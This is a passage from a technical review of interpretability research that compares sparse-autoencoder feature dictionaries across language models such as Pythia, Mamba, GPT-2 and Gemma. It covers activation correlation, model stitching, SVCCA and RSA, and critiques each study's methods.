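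Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the 60% are consistently present after the change of architecture is too strong, because a feature with a best match of 0.1 in both models also has a difference of 0. Such a feature is probably absent from both, or a product of noise in the original dictionary. The subtraction isolates the effect of architecture but discards the level of the match. It also cannot show whether abstract features recur between two transformers as reliably as token-level ones, since the comparison between transformers is the one being subtracted.

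Features with a clearly negative difference are the natural place to look for concepts that only the transformer has, but a single feature's difference is hard to interpret because it rests on one retrained Pythia. The GPT-2 neuron study averaged over four other copies, and a similar set of Pythia models would show how much a feature's best match varies from seed to seed. In the published version, Wang and colleagues say they could not identify any feature specific to one architecture, because they could not distinguish a real difference from an abstract theme with uneven strengths. They warn that methods that train one dictionary on two models can also mistake a shared concept for two different ones.

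### Matching at equal relative depth

Although the search covered all of Mamba's layers, most Pythia features matched a Mamba feature at about the same relative depth, or twice the layer number, as with "more or less". One exception is the Pythia feature for intellectual works, which is at layer 7 while its match is at layer 19 instead of 14. Pythia's final layer also departs from the pattern. Wang and colleagues suspect that the SAE there is of lower quality because that layer's residual stream differs so much from the others.

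When the search runs in the opposite direction, Mamba's first five layers mostly match Pythia's first two, and its first seven match Pythia's first three, in both cases one more Mamba layer than strict doubling would predict. Simple features seem to take up a larger part of Mamba's depth than of Pythia's. Wang and colleagues use this to explain why Mamba features have closer matches in Pythia (0.74 on average) than Pythia features have in Mamba (0.68). Between the two Pythia models, the direction of the search makes almost no difference.

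Complexity may also explain why matches get worse with depth, but the argument is indirect. Wang and colleagues inferred from the falling correlations that late features are more complex, without plotting the ratings by layer. "Automated Interpretability Metrics" provides some independent support, showing that in trained transformers a typical feature's activations are spread over more different tokens in deeper layers. The mix of features therefore probably causes at least part of the decline. Comparing features of equal complexity at different layers would show whether depth has a separate effect.

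### RWKV and later comparisons

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with RWKV-169M, a hybrid of a transformer and a recurrent network, which is an older design that also reads text through a running state. The preprint reports that nearly all the conclusions carry over, with somewhat lower scores. The published version gives averages for all three models in both directions:

| Features from | Best match in Pythia | Best match in Mamba | Best match in RWKV |
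|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | – | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.74 | – | 0.71 |
| RWKV | 0.49 | 0.55 | – |

Features from the other two models have reasonable matches in RWKV, but RWKV's own features often have no good match in either of them. RWKV may have learned many features that the others lack, or its SAEs may contain more noise. Wang and colleagues mention SAE training as a possible cause and do not claim that Mamba is more similar to a transformer than RWKV is. Comparing two SAEs trained on RWKV from different seeds would help distinguish these explanations, because features that are only noise should match badly between those SAEs too.

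Repeating the experiment with 2.8-billion-parameter models gave higher scores in all three comparisons. Part of the rise comes from the dictionaries, since two SAEs for the same model also agree better (0.878 instead of 0.806). The gap between the Mamba result and the Pythia control did not shrink (0.044 for the small models and 0.055 for the large ones). The control changed slightly, because the second transformer was Pythia-2.8B-v0, an earlier release that may differ from the first in more than its seed. Wang and colleagues report no complexity ratings for the large models, so their result on feature type is based only on the small ones.

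Ognev and colleagues more recently reported a much lower figure. They matched separately trained dictionaries for four models, and the median best-match correlation over the six pairs of models was 0.44. Poor dictionaries are unlikely to be the main reason, because two SAEs trained on the same Qwen3 model from different seeds reached 0.770, not far below the corresponding figure for Pythia. Compared with these same-model figures, the correlation fell much further between their models than between Pythia and Mamba. The two results are not strictly comparable, because one is a median and the other a mean, and Wang and colleagues could search 24 layers for each match. But Pythia and Mamba also share a tokenizer and training text, which may account for much of their agreement. Training two otherwise identical models on different text, and matching their dictionaries in the same way, would measure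 the effect of the text.

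## GPT-2 small and medium: structural features transfer more evenly than semantic ones

Most of the disagreement between the Pythia and Mamba dictionaries also appeared between two dictionaries trained on the same model. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by using one dictionary for both models. They transfer a dictionary trained on a smaller model to a larger one with a fitted map, then check which features still work. Their study appeared at NeurIPS under a slightly different title, *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025). It covers one pair of models from each of the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2 families, but its results on feature types come mainly from GPT-2.

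### Two maps between residual streams

Model stitching began with image-recognition networks. Researchers run the first layers of one network, pass the output through a simple learned map, and feed the result into the last layers of another network. If the combined network still works, the two networks presumably represent similar information in a similar form at the point where they are joined.

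Chen and colleagues join language models at the residual stream. For a smaller model A and a larger model B, they fit one map up and one map down:

$$T_\uparrow(h_A) = h_A P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow, \qquad T_\downarrow(h_B) = h_B P_\downarrow + b_\downarrow$$

Maps of this form are called affine. They can rotate, stretch and shift a space, but they cannot compute anything new, such as whether two features occur together. The two maps are trained together to minimize

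$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L} ={}& \text{MSE}\big(T_\uparrow(h_A),\,h_B\big) + \text{MSE}\big(T_\downarrow(h_B),\,h_A\big)\\ &+ \alpha\,\text{MSE}\big(T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(h_A)),\,h_A\big) + \alpha\,\text{MSE}\big(T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(h_B)),\,h_B\big)\end{aligned}$$

Here MSE is the mean squared difference between two vectors. The first two terms train each map to reproduce the other model's vector for the same token. The last two train the maps to undo each other. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 worked well. The maps cannot undo each other perfectly, because GPT-2 medium's vectors have 1,024 numbers and GPT-2 small's have only 768.

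The training never uses the models' predictions, so they are a separate test. In the table, "small into large" means that the small model runs up to the join and the large model finishes. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token, and the percentages compare it with the loss of the model that finishes.

| Pair | Layers joined | Relative depths | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small |
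|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m and 160m | 3 and 4 | 0.50 and 0.33 | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 6 and 10 | 0.50 and 0.42 | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9.1%) |
| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | 20 and 33 | 0.77 and 0.79 | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8.3%) |

The rise of 0.31 from GPT-2 small into medium means the correct token typically gets about 27% less probability than GPT-2 medium alone gives it. For Gemma, the reduction is about 60%.

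Chen and colleagues conclude that the weaker model limits how well a combination performs. The combination of GPT-2 small into medium fits this conclusion, since it performs almost exactly as well as GPT-2 small alone. The other five combinations perform clearly worse than either of their models alone, so the maps must also lose information that the receiving layers need.

Sending a vector to the other model's space and back raises the loss much less. The increase is under 1% for the small model's vectors, and 1.4% (GPT-2) to 13% (Gemma) for the large model's. These figures are weaker evidence of shared features than they may seem, because a larger space has room for any vector from a smaller one. The round trip could therefore succeed for the small model's vectors even if the two models had nothing in common.

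The layers in the table do not show where in a network features transfer best, because Chen and colleagues picked only one layer of each small model. They joined it to the large model's layer with the highest SVCCA score, computed on residual stream vectors rather than decoder directions, and left the effect of layer choice to future work. The paired layers are not always at the same relative depth. For example, the layer halfway through Pythia-70m was most similar to one a third of the way through Pythia-160m.

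### Carrying a dictionary into a larger model

To apply model A's dictionary to model B's vectors, Chen and colleagues merge the two maps with its encoder and decoder, which is possible because the maps are affine. Substituting $h_B P_\downarrow + b_\downarrow$ for $x$ in the encoder gives

$$f'(h_B) = \sigma\big(h_B\,P_\downarrow W_{\text{enc}} + b_\downarrow W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

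and the decoder directions become $d'_i = d_i P_\uparrow$. The result is an ordinary SAE for model B. Feature $i$ keeps its number, so nobody has to search for its partner, and two features cannot end up with the same one.

Without further training, the transferred dictionaries perform poorly. GPT-2 small's dictionary leaves unexplained 11% of the variance in its own model's activations and 39% of the variance in GPT-2 medium's. The unexplained share rises from 17% to 52% for the Pythia pair and from 21% to 42% for the Gemma pair. Chen and colleagues point out that a transferred dictionary can read from and write to only part of the larger model's activation space, at most 768 of 1,024 dimensions for GPT-2.

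In GPT-2, this restriction cannot be the main cause. Mapping medium's vectors down and back up raises the loss by only 0.04, even though they pass through the same 768 dimensions. The dictionary raises the loss by 0.08 in GPT-2 small, where it was trained, but by 0.96 when transferred to GPT-2 medium, far more than 0.04 and 0.08 combined. So the mapped vectors must carry a good deal of information that medium's later layers use but the small model's dictionary misses, either because it lacks the features or because it fails to detect them. In Gemma, the separate increases of 0.30 and 0.50 nearly add up to the combined increase of 0.85.

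The transferred dictionary is more useful as a starting point for training. In the Pythia pair, a dictionary initialized from it explained about 90% of the variance after 30–50% less computation than one initialized randomly. Its features also stayed closer to their initial directions, which suggests that many started near suitable ones, although any dictionary tends to keep traces of its starting point.

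### What counts as structural

Chen and colleagues then asked which kinds of features transfer. They had Gemma-2-9B-it, a version of Gemma trained to follow instructions, rewrite each sentence five times. They told it to keep punctuation and function words such as "the" and "and", and to replace the other words with words from unrelated fields. They classified features that fire somewhere in the original sentence and in all five rewrites as structural, and the rest as semantic.

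This division differs from the one between token-level and abstract features, as the table shows. "But" and "apples" are illustrations, and the other entries describe features in Pythia-70m's dictionary.

| | Structural | Semantic |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level | The word "But" | The word "apples"; the ending "-bility" |
| Responds to many different words | A noun after "the"; the item after "and" in a list | Geometric concepts |

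The features for "But" and "apples" are equally simple, but the rewriting keeps "But" and removes "apples". So even if structural features transfer better than semantic ones, token-level features do not necessarily transfer better than abstract ones.

The sorting can also mislabel a semantic feature as structural. One of the original sentences offers a promo code for a game, and its rewrites mention a "discount coupon", a "discount code" or an "offer code". A feature for shopping discounts would fire on all six versions and so count as structural.

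Features that fire often are also more likely to count as structural, whatever they respond to. Suppose a feature fires at random on one token in ten, and each version of a sentence has 15 tokens. The chance that it fires at least once in a given version is $1 - 0.9^{15} \approx 0.79$, and the chance that it fires in all six is about 0.25. For a feature that fires on one token in a hundred, the chance of firing in all six is less than one in 100,000.

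### Attribution correlation and the split among semantic features

To score each feature, Chen and colleagues adapted the score $f_i(t)\,v_i(t')$ that Bricken and colleagues devised for one-layer models, the product of a feature's strength and its logit weight for the next token. With primes on $f$ and $v$ for the transferred version in the large model, the attribution correlation is

$$\text{Corr}_t\big(f_i(t)\,v_i(t'),\; f'_i(t)\,v'_i(t')\big)$$

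A high value means the original and transferred features fire on the same tokens and affect the right answer in similar proportion. The value is negative if they fire together but push the prediction in opposite directions, as a few appear to do. In the middle of a deep network, the logit weights are only a rough guide to a feature's effect.

A low value cannot come from two dictionaries dividing the same features differently, because there is no second dictionary. But it may mean only that the map failed to capture a feature that the larger model has.

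Between GPT-2 small and medium, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features were over-represented among both the best and the worst transfers. Chen and colleagues show this as two overlapping distributions but do not say how many features are in each group.

They repeated the test on the other two pairs and describe the patterns as "somewhat similar". Structural features again transferred well, and some semantic features again did not. They do not mention a group of semantic features that transferred especially well in these pairs, so the evidence for such a group comes only from GPT-2.

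The study does not list which semantic features transfer and which don't, so it is hard to tell what separates them, but another of its experiments provides a clue. Chen and colleagues computed a direction in Gemma-2-2B that makes the model answer in a particular language, mapped it to Gemma-2-9B, and counted how many of 163 English prompts got an answer in that language. They compared this count with the one for a direction computed in Gemma-2-9B itself.

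| Language | Direction from Gemma-2-9B | Direction mapped from Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| French | 9% | 69% |

A direction for a whole language is abstract, since it covers all the words of that language, yet some of these directions transfer almost perfectly and others hardly at all. Transfer tended to work better for languages that are more common in OpenWebText, the web text used to train the maps. Rare semantic features may fail to transfer because they also seldom appear in that text. The French row shows that a direction computed in the model itself is not always a reliable standard.

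### Features with a known function

In GPT-2 small and medium, Chen and colleagues tested three features that are easier to recognise by what they do inside the model than by the text they respond to.

Two were entropy features, which change how confident a prediction is without favouring any particular token. They add a large vector to the residual stream in directions that have almost no direct effect on the output step. The model rescales the stream just before that step, so the added vector shrinks everything else and brings the scores of all tokens closer together. After the transfer, both features still fired strongly and pointed in directions that have almost no direct effect on GPT-2 medium's output step. Unlike a correlation over text, this evidence depends on how each feature's direction relates to the larger model's weights.

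The third was an attention deactivation feature. Attention heads, the parts of a layer that draw on earlier tokens, often attend to the marker at the start of the text when they are inactive. When this feature fires, a later head attends more to that marker and so contributes less. Removing the feature's contribution to the head's input reduced attention to the marker in GPT-2 small, and did the same for a head in GPT-2 medium after the transfer.

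But in GPT-2 medium the feature also had the opposite effect on another head, which Chen and colleagues call somewhat mysterious. More than 200 heads come after the point where the feature enters, so a search might well find one that responds in either direction. The result would be stronger if they had compared the feature's effects with those of random features on the same heads.

### Do larger models spend extra dimensions on specific meanings?

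Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use most of their additional dimensions to represent increasingly specific meanings, while the part of the space that represents the structure of language stays similar. This would explain why structural features transfer evenly and some semantic ones do not.

Frequency is a simpler explanation. If a map loses a feature that fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens with strength $s$, the average squared error rises by roughly $p s^2$. Losing a structural feature that fires on one token in ten therefore adds about a thousand times more error than losing an equally strong semantic feature that fires on one token in ten thousand. Because there are more features than dimensions, the map cannot fit each feature separately, so training will favour the frequent ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this in their appendix. Comparing structural and semantic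 features that fire equally often would show whether the type of feature matters.

The direction of the transfer is also a problem for the suggestion, which is about features that a larger model has and a smaller one lacks. The test used only the smaller model's dictionary, which contains no such features. It is also unclear why greater specificity in the larger model would make the smaller model's features fail to transfer. If GPT-2 small had one feature for fruit and GPT-2 medium had separate ones for apples and pears, a linear map could recover "fruit" by adding the two. A better test would train a dictionary on GPT-2 medium, transfer it to GPT-2 small, and check whether the features that fail are mostly the specific ones.

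Extra dimensions may instead reduce interference between features the model already has. When a model has more features than dimensions, their directions must overlap, which causes interference. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) argues from a small artificial model that widening a network reduces this interference, so the loss falls even if the network learns no new features. For random directions in $m$ dimensions, the average squared overlap is $1/m$, so going from GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions to GPT-2 medium's 1,024 would reduce it by a quarter.

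The study found a similar relation between width and loss in open language models. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the supporting measurements concern the output step, where each token counts as one feature, and do not show what causes the improvement in the rest of the network. Both accounts could be partly right, and the GPT-2 result is not evidence for one over the other.

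### How far the result extends

Two models can be stitched together successfully even if they represent different things. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) stitched networks trained on different tasks, and even clustered random noise, into image classifiers. A map trained only to produce right answers can succeed as long as the classes arrive in separate clusters, whatever those clusters stood for. Such misleading success is less likely for the maps between language models, because they had to reproduce the other model's vectors token by token.

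A model may be unable to use mapped vectors even when they closely match its own. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) fitted a linear map from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M that reached a cosine similarity of about 0.97, where 1 means identical directions. When they replaced the larger model's vectors with the mapped ones, its question-answering accuracy fell from 8.8% to 0.3%. The mapped vectors were far too short because the training had used vectors scaled to length 1, but correcting their length raised accuracy only to 0.8%.

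This finding is consistent with the GPT-2 result, because Chen and colleagues' maps used unscaled vectors and passed a similar test, in which the receiving model had to predict text from the mapped vectors. But the finding does show that a high similarity score cannot replace such a test.

Within a model family, maps of this kind may also work at much larger scale. *VERS* (2026) maps a direction that makes a reasoning model express less doubt from a model with 1.7 billion parameters to three larger ones, the largest with 235 billion. After the researchers tuned its strength, the direction reduced paragraphs of doubt by 88–92% in all three. This direction is abstract, since doubt can be expressed in many words, and it transfers well, but it was chosen individually rather than sampled from a dictionary.

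The evidence is much less favourable for transfer between model families. Chen and colleagues joined only models that share a tokenizer and training data. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) fitted affine maps between many independently trained models and found that the maps failed almost entirely at early and middle layers and worked only at the last one or two. The quality of the combined models' text depended strongly on how many tokens their tokenizers shared.

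Their maps may have failed partly because they were fitted on only 4,000 examples, compared with 180,000 text samples for the GPT-2 maps. But Chen and colleagues joined the two GPT-2 models at their middle layers, so the even transfer of structural features may depend on the models' shared tokenizer and training text.

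## Pythia and Gemma dictionaries: the geometry of matched features agrees most in middle layers

Chen and colleagues had to fit a linear map to move features from one model to another. Such a map can work well only if the two models arrange their features similarly. Lan and colleagues measured that arrangement directly in a study released in October 2024 and last revised in May 2025.

Lan and colleagues hypothesize that even if two dictionaries contain different individual features, the spaces those features span could still match after a rotation. They call this analogous feature universality, and they explicitly do not make the stronger claim that both models learn the same features.

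### Pairing features and filtering the pairs

The two main comparisons are between Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, and between Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, two generations of a small open model from Google. Lan and colleagues used publicly available dictionaries, with 32,768 entries per layer for Pythia and 16,384 for Gemma. For each combination of layers, they took these steps:

1. Run both models over the same text, and pair each feature of the smaller model with the feature of the larger one that has the highest activation correlation.
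2. Remove a pair if any of a feature's five strongest activations falls on a line break, a space, a common punctuation mark or padding.
3. Remove a pair if the two features have no token in common among their top five, or if their correlation is below 0.1.
4. Remove cases where several features have the same partner.
5. Stack the remaining decoder directions in two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, so that row $i$ of each belongs to pair $i$, and compute SVCCA and RSA.
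6. Shuffle the pairing 100 times and count how often the shuffled scores are as high as the real one.

The text samples were small, with 30,000 tokens for Pythia and 22,500 for Gemma, compared with the million Wang and colleagues used. With 16 active features per token, the Pythia sample gives 480,000 activations, an average of about 15 per feature, and rare features fire far less often. Two features that each fire only once, on the same token, have a correlation of 1 even if they respond to different things, so some pairs must be accidental. Accidental pairs should lower the geometric scores, so they are unlikely to explain the high ones, but they could make a layer with many rare features look less similar than it is. Tripling the sample to 90,000 tokens gave a similar pattern across layers, as did using text from a different collection.

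### How SVCCA and RSA compare two sets of directions

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, introduced the first score to compare layers of image-recognition networks. It begins with a singular value decomposition, which finds the axes along which the rows of a matrix vary and orders them from most to least important:

$$X = U_X S_X V_X^\top, \qquad Y = U_Y S_Y V_Y^\top$$

Keeping the first $k$ columns of $U_X$ and $U_Y$ discards minor axes, which are mostly noise. The next step looks for the weights $a$ and $b$ that make the two sets agree best:

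$$\rho_1 = \max_{a,b}\ \text{corr}\big(U_{X,k}\,a,\; U_{Y,k}\,b\big), \qquad \text{SVCCA}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\rho_i$$

The column $U_{X,k}\,a$ gives each feature's position along some axis of model A's space. A high $\rho_1$ means paired features have similar relative positions along an axis of each space. The later $\rho_i$ come from repeating the search with axes unrelated to those already used.

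The number of axes in the average matters a great deal. Raghu and colleagues kept enough to explain 99% of the variance. Lan and colleagues describe their score as the mean of the "top" correlations, and their random scores suggest that they used only one. When $n$ pairs are random, a single correlation has an average size of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\,(n-1)}}$$

This is 0.05 for 228 pairs and 0.12 for 46, exactly the random scores they report for groups of those sizes. Averaging over two axes would give about 0.08 and 0.17. If this inference is right, their SVCCA scores describe only the axis along which each set of directions varies most and leave out the hundreds of other dimensions.

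RSA comes from neuroscience, where Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, proposed it for relating brain activity, behaviour and computational models. It uses all dimensions. For each model, it lists the distance between every two features, and then it correlates the rank order of the two lists:

$$D_{ij}(X) = \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert, \qquad \text{RSA}(X,Y) = \text{Spearman}\big(D(X),\,D(Y)\big)$$

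*Representational geometry* explains that the advantage is not having to match each neuron in one system to a unit in the other. In neuroscience, the rows are usually stimuli that both systems receive, so they match automatically. Here the rows are features, which have to be paired first, so the score is only as reliable as the pairing.

Suppose three features in model A form a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5, and their counterparts in model B form the same triangle, rotated. The distances are the same, so RSA is 1. If the rows for model B are in the wrong order, A's distances of 3, 4 and 5 might be paired with 5, 3 and 4, and RSA would be −0.5 even though the triangles are identical.

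### Scores by layer

In every model that Lan and colleagues compared layer by layer, layer 0 had no significant similarity to any layer of the other model. Almost all other combinations were significant, usually with a p-value of 0.01 or less. Most comparisons involve thousands of pairs, which makes significance easy to reach, so the size of the scores is more informative. With 5,000 random pairs, a correlation averages only about 0.01, and a score of 0.05 would be significant.

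Between the Pythia models, both scores were highest when layers 2 and 3 of Pythia-70m were compared with layers 4 to 7 of Pythia-160m. These layers are at relative depths of about 0.3 to 0.6 in both models. The last layer of Pythia-70m was most similar to late layers of Pythia-160m, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that features recur at similar relative depths.

The scores can change sharply with small changes in the method. For layer 2 of Pythia-70m and layer 3 of Pythia-160m, SVCCA was 0.03 when several features could share a partner and 0.35 when they could not. Lan and colleagues suspect errors in the matching. If SVCCA follows a single axis, the scores may also differ because removing some features can change which axis is the main one, and the score then describes a different property of the features.

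For the Gemma models, scores were again highest between middle layers and lower in late ones, but the evidence on early layers is thin. Apart from layer 0, the comparison covers only four of Gemma-1-2B's 18 layers (6, 10, 12 and 17) and six of Gemma-2-2B's 26. Layer 2 of Gemma-2-2B had very low scores, but the earliest layer it was compared with was a third of the way through Gemma-1-2B, so the scores could reflect this difference in depth rather than a lack of similarity between early layers. A comparison of Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B also had its highest scores in the middle layers.

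RSA scores follow the same general pattern as SVCCA scores but are much lower, which Lan and colleagues take as a sign that pairwise distances agree less well. Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version, which is the same model with some additional training, scored 0.84 on SVCCA at layer 12 but only 0.25 on RSA. An RSA of 0.2 between separately trained models is therefore not far below the score for these two closely related models.

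One reason for the low values may be that most features in a dictionary are unrelated. Decoder directions usually have equal length. If they are random in a space of 2,048 dimensions, almost all pairs are nearly perpendicular, and the distance between two directions of length 1 is typically within about 1% of $\sqrt{2}$. RSA ranks these nearly equal distances, so small irregularities in the two dictionaries can outweigh the few distances that reflect related meanings.

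Lan and colleagues compared Llama models at only one layer, because the library they used had only one dictionary for Llama 3-8B-Instruct. They compared it with a dictionary for Llama 3.1-8B at the same layer, 25 of 32. SVCCA was 0.3, similar to late layers of Pythia and Gemma, and the average activation correlation was 0.66. Only 7% of the Llama 3.1 pairs, about 2,300, passed the filters. The two dictionaries also differed in size and activation function. The result is consistent with a decline in late layers, but showing a decline would require a comparison with a middle layer.

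### What the filters remove

The filters usually leave 10–30% of the pairs, so the scores describe a selected minority of features. Lan and colleagues report how many Pythia pairs remained at each stage. For layer 3 of Pythia-70m, the shares of its 32,768 features were:

| Layer of Pythia-160m | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left after the token filter | 81% | 24% | 25% | 50% | 44% | 22% |
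| Left after removing shared partners too | 18% | 10% | 15% | 21% | 18% | 10% |

The token filter probably does not explain the low scores of early layers, because it removes the fewest pairs there. When both layers are layer 1, 72% of pairs pass the filter, and layer 2 of Gemma-2-2B also loses fewer pairs than any later layer tested. Since removing punctuation pairs raises the scores, the early layers would probably score even lower without the filter.

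The next stage removes most of the early layers' pairs, because many features share a partner. This doesn't seem to cause the low scores either. When Lan and colleagues computed the scores with those pairs included, most changed only slightly.

The shares jump up and down from one layer to the next. Layer 3 of Pythia-160m, which produced the outlying SVCCA score of 0.03, keeps far fewer pairs than layers 2 and 4, whichever Pythia-70m layer it is compared with. Each layer has its own dictionary, so some of this variation probably comes from differences in dictionary quality.

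The token filter also removes some token-level features, such as those for commas and exclamation marks, but keeps others, such as those for brackets, colons and single words. It can remove abstract features too, if they happen to fire on punctuation. A model often gathers information about a sentence at its punctuation marks, so a feature that fires on "!" may respond to names in one sentence, while the feature matched to it responds to food in another. Lan and colleagues give this example to explain why such pairs lower the scores. They acknowledge that these features may represent real concepts that activation correlation matches badly.

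The requirement of a common token is harder on abstract features than on simple ones. Two features for the word "dog" will nearly always have it in common. Suppose instead that a theme involves 100 different words, and that the two models rank those words independently. The chance that the two top-five lists have at least one word in common is only about 23%:

$$1 - \frac{\binom{95}{5}}{\binom{100}{5}} \approx 0.23$$

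Real features for the same theme probably rank words more similarly than that, but the bias remains. The peak in the middle layers therefore mainly reflects features tied to particular words, and abstract features expressed in many different words have little influence on it.

### Emotions, countries and other groups

Lan and colleagues also tested whether features with related meanings are arranged more similarly across models than whole dictionaries are. GPT-4 generated lists of words for categories such as emotions and countries, and the researchers removed words that often mean something else. They assigned a feature to a category if one of its words was among the five tokens that activated the feature most strongly. The table compares layer 3 of Pythia-70m with layer 5 of Pythia-160m, and layer 12 of Gemma-1-2B with layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B. Scores for randomly shuffled pairs are in brackets.

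| Group | Pythia pairs | Pythia SVCCA | Pythia RSA | Gemma pairs | Gemma SVCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 (0.05) | 0.10 | 228 | 0.46 (0.06) |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.09 | 105 | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 (0.12) | 0.22 | 51 | 0.30 (0.11) |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 (0.14) | 0.10 | 21 | 0.39 (0.17) |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 (0.15) | 0.18 | 36 | 0.66 (0.15) |
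| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 (0.15) | 0.46 | 35 | 0.60 (0.12) |

All of these SVCCA scores are significant except the one for countries in Gemma, which has a p-value of 0.07. The groups are difficult to rank because random scores are higher in small groups, where a few pairs can line up by accident. The 0.83 for emotions comes from 24 pairs, while the 0.59 for time comes from 228. In Gemma, people and roles score higher than emotions. The groups also overlap, since every calendar word is on the list for time.

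Because word lists define these groups, they consist of token-level features. The features in the emotion group fire on words such as "pain" and "smile", but they may not respond to emotion expressed in other words. Some may have nothing to do with emotion. For example, the most common words in the Pythia-70m group are "free" and "pain", with four features each, and "free" often refers to prices.

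Lan and colleagues say that no word is over-represented enough to explain the high score, but "free", "pain" and "smile" account for 11 of the 25 word matches in the group. Features for the same word probably lie close together in any model. If SVCCA follows a single axis, one such cluster could be enough to produce the high score. Suppose the four "free" features are at one end of the main axis in both models and the other 20 are at the opposite end. The score would be 1 even if the two models arranged those 20 features completely differently in every other dimension.

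RSA is less affected by a single cluster, and for emotions it is fairly high at 0.46. The highest RSA of any group is 0.76, for 32 features that fire on names of months, which makes them the study's clearest case of a whole arrangement recurring in two models. This agrees with the earlier finding that features for months form a circle in several models. A circle fixes all the distances between its members, so two models that both have one should have a high RSA.

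Lan and colleagues conclude that in many categories, features with related meanings are arranged more similarly across models than other features are. As evidence, they report that every concept group scored higher than randomly selected sets of features of the same size. But only the concept groups consisted of features with highly correlated activations, so they may score higher because their pairs are well matched rather than because of what the features mean. Lan and colleagues suggest a fairer test for future work, drawing the same number of well-correlated pairs from the entire dictionary.

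### A Pythia with random weights

SAEs find single-token features even in models with random weights, so two dictionaries might look similar because of the text alone. To test this, Lan and colleagues randomised all of Pythia-70m's weights except the token embeddings, then trained a dictionary on each layer.

These dictionaries explained 63–80% of the variance in the random model's vectors, almost as much as the 70–82% for the trained model. But their features had very little in common with those of the trained Pythia-70m. SVCCA and RSA were very low even between corresponding layers, and only about 1% of pairs survived the filters. The text and the token table are therefore not enough to reproduce the trained model's arrangement of features.

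The dictionaries in this experiment were not as good as those in the main comparison. Lan and colleagues trained them on 100 million tokens, while the public Pythia dictionaries were trained on 8.2 billion. At layers 2 and 4, one of the dictionaries trained on fewer tokens had almost no similarity to the public dictionary for the same trained model, so a low score at those layers could come from the dictionaries rather than the random weights. A further test would be to compare dictionaries from two different random models. If those were also similar, some of the agreement between trained models might not depend on training.

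### Why the middle layers might agree most

Lan and colleagues suggest that scores fall in late layers because the features there are too specific or complex. They also cite researchers who found that middle layers were best for changing a model's behaviour, such as making it flatter users less or stop refusing requests. They conclude that middle layers are best at representing concepts. Their scores don't show this directly, because they measure agreement between two models rather than how well either one represents concepts.

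Their explanation for early layers, that these have little meaningful content to compare, is also incomplete, because the many single-word features there can match closely in activation. The two models seem to lack a common arrangement of those features. Features for "dog" and "cat" can be computed from the tokens alone, but they may be placed close together only after later layers have processed how the words are used. This would explain both results, but nobody has tested it on these dictionaries. For the two Gemma-2 models, *Semantic Convergence* likewise reports some of the highest activation correlations in early and late layers, where the geometric scores are low.

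In *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026), an independent researcher found a similar advantage for middle layers without pairing features. He rotated the residual stream vectors of Pythia-70m copies trained from different seeds to line up with those of one copy, then applied that copy's dictionary to them. The dictionary explained 85–99% of the variance after the rotation, with the best results in the middle of the network, whereas before it the dictionary did worse at most layers than predicting the average vector. But random noise with matching average and covariance reached 94–98%, so a high score may show only that the vectors have a similar overall spread.

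Differences between dictionaries could also produce a peak. When Lan and colleagues trained two dictionaries with different seeds on the same Pythia-70m model, SVCCA between corresponding layers averaged only 0.376. If dictionaries are easier to reproduce in middle layers, those layers will score higher in any comparison between models, even if the models are equally similar at every depth. Separating the two effects would require a second set of dictionaries for every layer of each model, trained on as much text as the public ones.

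## Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B: the depth of the peak depends on the measure

Lan and colleagues compared the dictionaries of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which has about four times as many parameters, in their study of decoder geometry. In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues repeated the comparison with largely the same method, pairing features by activation correlation and scoring their geometry with SVCCA and RSA. Both studies found the most similar geometry near the middle of the two models, but the plain activation correlations were highest at the ends.

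### Where the geometric scores peak

Lan and colleagues report an SVCCA of 0.70 and an RSA of 0.195 between layer 11 of the 2B model and layer 21 of the 9B model. Random pairings scored 0.009 and 0.0004, respectively. Because the computation was slow, they ran only ten random pairings, at a single pair of layers. Even so, the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

Son and colleagues found their highest SVCCA, 0.73, between layers 14 and 19, and their highest RSA was 0.22. The table lists the layers they name in their results.

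| Gemma-2-2B layer | Relative depth | Gemma-2-9B layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.23 | 6 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 10 | 0.24 |
| 14 | 0.54 | 19 | 0.45 |
| 17 | 0.65 | 25 | 0.60 |
| 22 | 0.85 | 39 | 0.93 |

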